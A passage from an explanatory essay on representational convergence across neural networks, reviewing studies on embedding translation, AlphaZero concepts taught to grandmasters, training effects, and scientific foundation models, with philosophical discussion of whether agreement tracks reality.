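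Training also often fails with this method, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. For one pair of models, reducing one model's training vectors from a million to 50,000 lowered accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent, and reducing them to 10,000 lowered it to 1 per cent. Their hypothesis covers only models with the same training objective and medium.

To rank the right passage first among thousands on unrelated subjects, the translator mostly needs to preserve the topic. Medical records are more alike, so telling them apart requires finer distinctions, and accuracy on them fell sharply, though some of that drop must come from their unfamiliar vocabulary. A successful translation also doesn't show that single features match, because the translator can mix them. *mini-vec2vec* (2025), a follow-up that uses linear transformations, can mix them too. However, vec2vec does show that two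 models' vectors can share enough structure to identify the translation without any examples, which is much stronger evidence of shared information than a high similarity score.

### Teaching people a machine's concepts

If one system has a concept that another lacks, the second may still be able to learn it. Wentworth claims, in discussing the islanders and snow, that the second system should learn it quickly. Chess can be used to test this, because DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself.

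AlphaZero and human players share many concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the program's internal vectors. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, and its experience had little in common with a grandmaster's apart from the rules and the aim of winning. But strong play doesn't always bring a system closer to human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers that account for its strength.

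In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and that one agent can pass to another. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations of the game. They looked for directions in the network's activations that involved as few neurons as possible and gave higher values to positions in the continuation it preferred than to positions in those it rejected. Such a direction might represent a long-term plan.

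They kept a direction only if it passed two tests. First, another AI system that lacked the concept had to learn to play positions of that kind better by studying examples. Second, the direction had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that the first test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

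Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, whereas most players would press an attack on the black king with a rook. AlphaZero's plan is slow, but it is the only way to keep its advantage. The grandmasters took a first test, studied AlphaZero's moves and then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44.

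Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles over the whole study, or about 12 to 16 per test, so the gains amount to roughly five, three, two and one more puzzles solved. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of all four improving. The study describes no control group, so practice or an easier second set of puzzles could account for some of the gains. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary.

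Still, the result fits the useful abstraction hypothesis well. Two very different learners had learned different concepts from the same game, and one could apparently learn some of the other's from a few examples. The result is also consistent with the unique abstraction hypothesis if human players hadn't yet found these concepts.

The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts for being teachable. The 97.6 per cent rejection rate doesn't mean that nearly all its concepts are too hard for people to learn, because many of the rejected directions may not have been concepts at all, and the test used another AI system as the student, not a person.

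It is also unclear how new the concepts were. Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break with the usual human principles. The grandmasters may therefore have learned when to apply concepts they already had. If so, the study is stronger evidence that humans and AlphaZero share basic concepts than that humans can acquire entirely new ones. Teaching a second group of grandmasters an equally complicated but arbitrary rule from the same number of examples would show whether AlphaZero's concepts are unusually easy to learn.

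## Does the similarity come from the world or from shared data and design?

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so the concepts it shares with grandmasters probably come from chess itself. Most comparisons between models don't allow such a clear inference, because the models have other things in common that could make them alike. Vision and language models learn from photographs and texts that people made about the same things. Nearly all of them use the same basic design, the transformer, and many have similar training objectives.

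| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The structure of the world | Capable models agree even when their data, design and objective all differ, and they also agree on unfamiliar inputs |
| Overlapping human-made data | Models group by training data, and similarity falls as the overlap shrinks |
| Shared architecture | Models with the same design are alike even before training |
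| Shared objective or training procedure | Models with the same training method agree, while others differ even on the same data |

All four could be partly true. The world and the data are the hardest to separate, because the data describe the world. In Huh and colleagues' idealised case, networks learn how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. In the earlier example, where 10 of every 100 scenes had a car, 20 had a road and 8 had both, the ratio was 4. If photographers skip 10 of the 12 empty roads, the ratio in the remaining 90 photographs is 7.2. A vision model trained on these photographs and a language model trained on their captions would both learn the higher figure, which partly reflects what people choose to photograph.

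### Three reasons to expect a single solution

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why training should lead different networks to the same representation. One is that each task rules out some representations. In the example of colour and shape, a network can group the four objects in 15 ways, treating the objects in each group as the same. If it only has to name the colour, it can use any of the four groupings that keep red objects apart from blue ones. If it also has to name the shape, it must keep all four objects apart, which leaves only one grouping.

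*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) similarly argues, from a theorem, that networks can converge as long as their tasks together cover the structure underlying the data. Huh and colleagues had suggested that limited energy or computing power might push specialised systems towards shortcuts and so make them diverge. *Disentangling Representations* argues that such limits could instead help systems converge by discouraging activity that no task needs.

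Vision models that did well on more tasks were more alike, which fits this argument. But tasks determine only which objects a network tells apart, so it could still place the four objects at the corners of a square or of a long, thin rectangle. People also choose the tasks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason as humans do, which could cause convergence on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

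Their second reason is that larger networks have more capacity, so they are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if one exists. This argument works only if there is a single best representation or all the best ones are alike. Nielsen and colleagues constructed two networks that make nearly identical predictions from very different representations, which shows that the best representations need not be alike.

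The remaining reason is that deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly. This would explain why large networks don't use their extra capacity to fit the same data in many different ways. But if all networks share this tendency, they could form similar concepts because of their design, whether or not the world is simple. Huh and colleagues suggest that the fundamental laws of nature are simple too, in which case the tendency would lead networks towards the truth. This is much less reassuring for concepts such as rice and brothers, which are far from fundamental laws.

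### What the training procedure and the objective decide

Shi and colleagues tested the idea of a single solution in two kinds of network simple enough for them to prove what training produces. The simpler one is a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx, where E and W are matrices of learned weights. For any invertible matrix V, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the data can't determine V. The starting weights affect it instead. Under gradient descent with extremely small steps, the quantity

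EEᵀ − WᵀW

stays constant throughout training, however much data the network sees.

A version with single numbers shows the consequence. Suppose a network encodes a gear's speed by multiplying it by e, and decodes it by multiplying the result by w. Reconstruction is perfect when we = 1, and training preserves c = e² − w². Together, these give

e² = (c + √(c² + 4)) / 2.

If c starts at 1.5, e² ends at 2. If c starts at −1.5, e² ends at 0.5. Now suppose the network encodes temperature in the same way, with its own two weights. One run starts with c = 1.5 for speed and −1.5 for temperature, and another starts with these values swapped. Both runs end with perfect reconstructions, but the first stretches differences in speed and the second stretches differences in temperature. If speed and temperature are uncorrelated and equally variable, the CKA between the two runs is

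(2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2) / (2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.47,

and more data will not raise it.

Weight decay removes the difference by pushing every run towards the same scale. It penalises e² + w², and when ew = 1 this sum is smallest if the two weights are the same size. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, runs without weight decay failed to agree reliably even on nearest neighbours, while runs with it agreed once they had about 4,000 training examples. The effect was weaker in networks trained on small computer-generated images. With 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, which the researchers had not expected.

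Their other theorem concerns networks that learn to distinguish pairs of inputs that belong together from random pairs. It compares two common objectives of this kind, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in an artificial world where the true distances between inputs are known. With enough data, InfoNCE recovers the true squared distance D between two inputs, while the spectral objective produces

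g(D) = 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)).

The constant t describes the artificial world. The smaller it is, the more closely inputs that belong together resemble each other. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order doesn't change, so every input has the same nearest neighbours as before, but the largest distance is now only 2.2 times the smallest instead of four times.

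In simulations, none of 96 pairs of learners with different objectives ranked all the distances among eight test inputs in the same order after 270 million examples, but 94 pairs did after 17 billion. Even after a trillion examples, their distances differed as the formula predicts. Real networks did not follow this pattern. When Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two objectives on 500,000 pictures, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs.

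Both theorems show that two networks can learn the same facts about the world and still get a low similarity score because of how they were trained. They don't establish how large this effect is in the models researchers usually compare.

### Changing one thing at a time

Experiments that vary the training data suggest that the data matters a great deal, though networks trained on different data can still be compatible. Huh and colleagues report that Lenc and Vedaldi successfully stitched together a network trained on pictures of objects and one trained on pictures of places. They also cite a 2022 study by Conwell and colleagues, which found that training data strongly affects how closely networks match brains. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zeyu Li's team that identified overlapping datasets and tasks as causes of similarity between models.

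Training objectives matter too. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, cite evidence from Ciernik and colleagues that models with similar objectives are more alike. Bansal and colleagues had earlier found that image networks trained without labels closely resemble those trained with them. The two findings are compatible, since different objectives may reduce similarity without removing it. Huh and colleagues saw such a reduction in CLIP, which became less similar to language models after further training to classify pictures.

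For architecture, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that predict how a simulated environment will change after an action. The networks all used the same kind of predictor and had the same objective and environments, but each received its images through a different fixed vision model. Three kinds of vision model were transformers, and one was a ResNet, an older convolutional design.

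The researchers measured each predictor's neighbour overlap with that of the best-performing network. During training, the overlap rose for most of the transformer-based networks but stayed low for the one with the ResNet. The rise wasn't just inherited from the vision models. Overlap was usually lower in the predictors at the start of training than in the vision models. It often recovered during training, but the predictors didn't generally become more like their own vision models as it did.

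Li and colleagues conclude that architecture strongly constrains convergence, but the ResNet-based network also performed much worse than the others. It succeeded 26 per cent of the time in an object-pushing task, compared with 68 to 90 per cent for the others. Its low overlap could therefore reflect poor performance as much as design, and testing a single convolutional model isn't enough to separate the two.

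### Untrained models and transplanted activations

If architecture alone made models alike, they would be alike before training. Usama and Chang compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 reasoning problems. The models' average CKA was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less alike, which is the opposite of what the Platonic Representation Hypothesis implies.

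The bias in uncorrected CKA could account for most of the untrained models' score. With 800 inputs, pure noise would score about 0.79 if the vectors had 3,000 numbers and 0.84 if they had 4,096, which are typical widths for models of this size. Training also tends to make a few directions dominate, which lowers the chance level, so some of the fall could be an artefact. But neighbour overlap fell too, from 0.592 to 0.435, and its chance level is only 5/799, or about 0.006, at any width, so the untrained models did agree well above chance about which problems were close together.

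They may simply have been sensitive to wording. An untrained network still mixes the vectors of the words in its input, so two prompts that share many words tend to end up close together in any network. The problems came from four benchmarks with different formats, which would make this kind of agreement easy to produce.

A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared models on pairs of concepts that were related in meaning but worded differently. In the only pair of models with a full untrained comparison, CKA was again far higher before training than after, at about 0.81 against 0.01, but neighbour overlap rose from 0.05–0.06 to 0.18–0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low CKA to a few very large activations in the trained models. Training therefore seems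 to make models more alike when related concepts are worded differently, although this result comes from one pair of models and a few dozen concepts.

The models' concepts may come more from human writing than from the world. In two of the four trained models, concepts that share a topic were closer together than expected by chance at every layer tested. Synonyms were in only one of the four. Models that had mostly learned which words people use together would show this pattern, because synonyms often replace each other instead of appearing side by side.

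Another of Usama and Chang's results doesn't fit well with the view that models agree because they have understood the world. The models were more alike on problems that at most four of the 14 solved (CKA 0.897) than on those that at least ten solved (0.830). Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. Mathematics was the exception, with scores of 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic. But a model can represent a question well without knowing the answer, so agreement on hard questions needn't mean that the models share a misunderstanding.

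Trained models also became less similar in their later layers. CKA between them was 0.875 before the point where a simple classifier could detect whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after it. Much of the difference between trained and untrained models may therefore come from the later layers, which prepare each model's output.

A model can't always use another model's vectors, even when they are similar to its own. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate one model's activations into another's. For three pairs of models, the translated activations could be matched to the right question out of 20 candidates 45 to 50 per cent of the time. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted them into the second model while it was writing. This shifted the output towards the original question for only one of the three pairs, in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the activations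 came from an unrelated question. Even in those 7 trials, the output was only loosely related to the question. For example, a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle.

Zhou and colleagues had much more success with countries and capitals, but their models shared a design and their test was more lenient. Both failures here involved the same receiving model, Mistral-7B, which differed from the successful one, Phi-3-mini, in size and training. The experiment shows that similarity doesn't guarantee transfer, but it doesn't show which difference prevented it.

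### Shared attributes, different weights

Bangachev and colleagues propose a model that gives the data, the design and the amount of training separate roles. They suppose that each input has a short list of attributes, and that a network represents it as

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η.

Z is a list of ones and zeros showing which attributes the input has, and it is the same for every network. M gives each attribute a weight, and ⊙ multiplies M and Z entry by entry. A turns each attribute into a direction, and η is noise. The weights and directions depend on the network's design and training.

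Suppose a robin, a sparrow and a bat have four attributes each, all with weight ½, and the attributes' directions are perpendicular. Each attribute that two animals share then adds ¼ to their dot product. If the robin shares three attributes with the sparrow and one with the bat, its dot products with them are 0.75 and 0.25. A network with somewhat different weights would give different values, but the sparrow would normally still be closer to the robin than the bat is. This would explain why neighbours match better across models than distances do.

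The researchers found some support for each part of the model. Lists of active features from sparse autoencoders often matched better between image and text models than the original vectors did, as we would expect if the attributes are what the models share. Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling the rest also made models more alike, which suggests that some differences come from design and training. Language models and text-embedding models agreed better about common English words than about rare ones. The pattern fitted noise inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise.

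English texts seldom discuss filial piety, so an English model's representation of it should be noisy. The English and Chinese models could then match poorly on filial piety even if both were learning the same concept.

The model doesn't explain where the attributes come from. A robin has wings because of biology, but people associate it with Christmas because of a British custom. Two language models could each learn both as attributes of robins.

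### Molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific models provide a better test because what they learn about atoms depends much less on human descriptions. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, including some general language models. Some read a molecule as a string of letters, some use the positions of its atoms in space, and some read the sequence or structure of a protein. They mainly measured similarity with a version of CKA limited to inputs that are close neighbours in both models.

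Models that read molecules as strings resembled models that take the positions of atoms more than vision models had resembled language models on the same measure. Models of protein sequence and protein structure matched nearly twice as well as the best pairs of string and position models for small molecules. These results support the view that the world causes convergence, because strings and coordinates look nothing alike. They also come close to Huh and colleagues' ideal condition, because the small molecules were near their most stable shapes, so a string and a set of positions contained much the same information.

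Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones were also more similar to the best model, UMA Medium. Shared data could explain part of this trend, because UMA Medium and many of the other accurate models had trained on OMat24, the dataset the test materials came from. But the trend also appeared within model families as the models grew larger and more accurate, which is harder to explain by shared data.

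On familiar materials, training data affected the models' similarity more than design did. Two models with different designs, eSEN and EqV2, that had both trained on OMat24 were more similar to each other than two eSEN models trained on different datasets. Weak models each captured different information.

The pattern reversed and models grouped by design on OMol25, a collection of molecules far outside most of the models' training data. Almost all of the models predicted poorly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models defaulted to representations that leave out key features of these molecules. For example, if every model encoded only a molecule's size, their representations would match but contain almost no information about the molecule. High similarity is therefore evidence of shared understanding only if the representations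 also support good predictions.

Accurate predictions in a narrow area weren't enough to make models alike either. The model MACE-OFF was accurate on small molecules but was not much like other accurate models. It did worse than one of them, Orb V3, on a more varied set of molecules. This supports the argument from many tasks, since a narrow task seems to allow unusual solutions.

Orb V3 also shows that a shared fact about physics can produce similarity without a shared design. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and some designs guarantee that the model's predicted energy doesn't change either. One version of Orb V3 has no such guarantee, but its training penalises predictions that change with rotation. It strongly resembled the models with the guarantee, while a version trained without the penalty resembled them only weakly.

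Shi and colleagues point out that these scores weren't calibrated, so the trend with accuracy needs checking. They also cite a 2026 study by Li and Walsh that found almost no overlap between the neighbours of single atoms in Orb V3 and in several other models. Edamadaka and colleagues averaged over all the atoms in each structure, so their models may agree about whole materials but not about the atoms inside them. Human choices also affect these data, because most of the materials models learned from energies that researchers had calculated with the same approximation to quantum mechanics. The models could therefore also agree on that approximation's errors.

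### Does agreement show that models are approaching reality?

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that scientific theories get closer to the truth as science advances. If models trained in different ways increasingly agree, the best explanation may be that they are all representing the same reality more accurately.

One objection is that the models are trained only on the part of reality that people record. Cameras capture roughly the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and people decide what to photograph, write about and measure. Adding datasets broadens the coverage, but each still depends on human instruments and interests. Physicists use different concepts at different scales. Treating light as rays is enough for designing spectacles, but not for explaining the colours of a soap film. Models trained only on quantum simulations might therefore share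 concepts quite unlike ours.

A defender can reply that choosing what to record doesn't create the patterns in the record. People who photograph birds don't decide that feathers and beaks go together. A concept can also be natural at one scale and useless at another. Temperature, for example, is a natural concept for a gas but useless for a single atom. This reply is convincing, but it supports having different good concepts for different scales better than it supports having a single set for every purpose. It also doesn't cover the strength of associations, which people's choices can change, as with the photographs of roads.

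The disjunction problem that *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises also applies here, because agreement between models doesn't establish what their internal states are about. Many philosophers hold that what a state is about depends on its function, meaning what it has evolved or learned to do for the rest of the system. But the paper accepts that the hypothesis also has a more modest reading, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. That reading is enough for most purposes here, since the natural abstraction hypothesis is about whether systems form the same concepts, not about the ultimate nature of reality. Transplants such as Zhou and colleagues' also partly test function, because they show what the receiving model does with a vector.

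*Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence and Huh and colleagues' mathematics, but not the Platonic interpretation. The mathematics compares only relations between inputs, and the idealised networks converge on how often things occur together in the data. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper suggests that human practice, under physical constraints, connects pictures and words. On this view, categories are useful groupings whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways, and the arrangement that networks share reflects a practice that changes over time.

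This seems right for many everyday concepts. Cars occur with roads because people build roads for cars. It is less convincing for molecules, because human practice doesn't determine which arrangements of atoms have low energy. Training models on texts from different decades would help test the idea. If practice is the main cause, the models' concepts should differ most for things whose use has changed, such as telephones. If their concepts of rivers and birds were similar, physical constraints would be the more likely explanation for those concepts.
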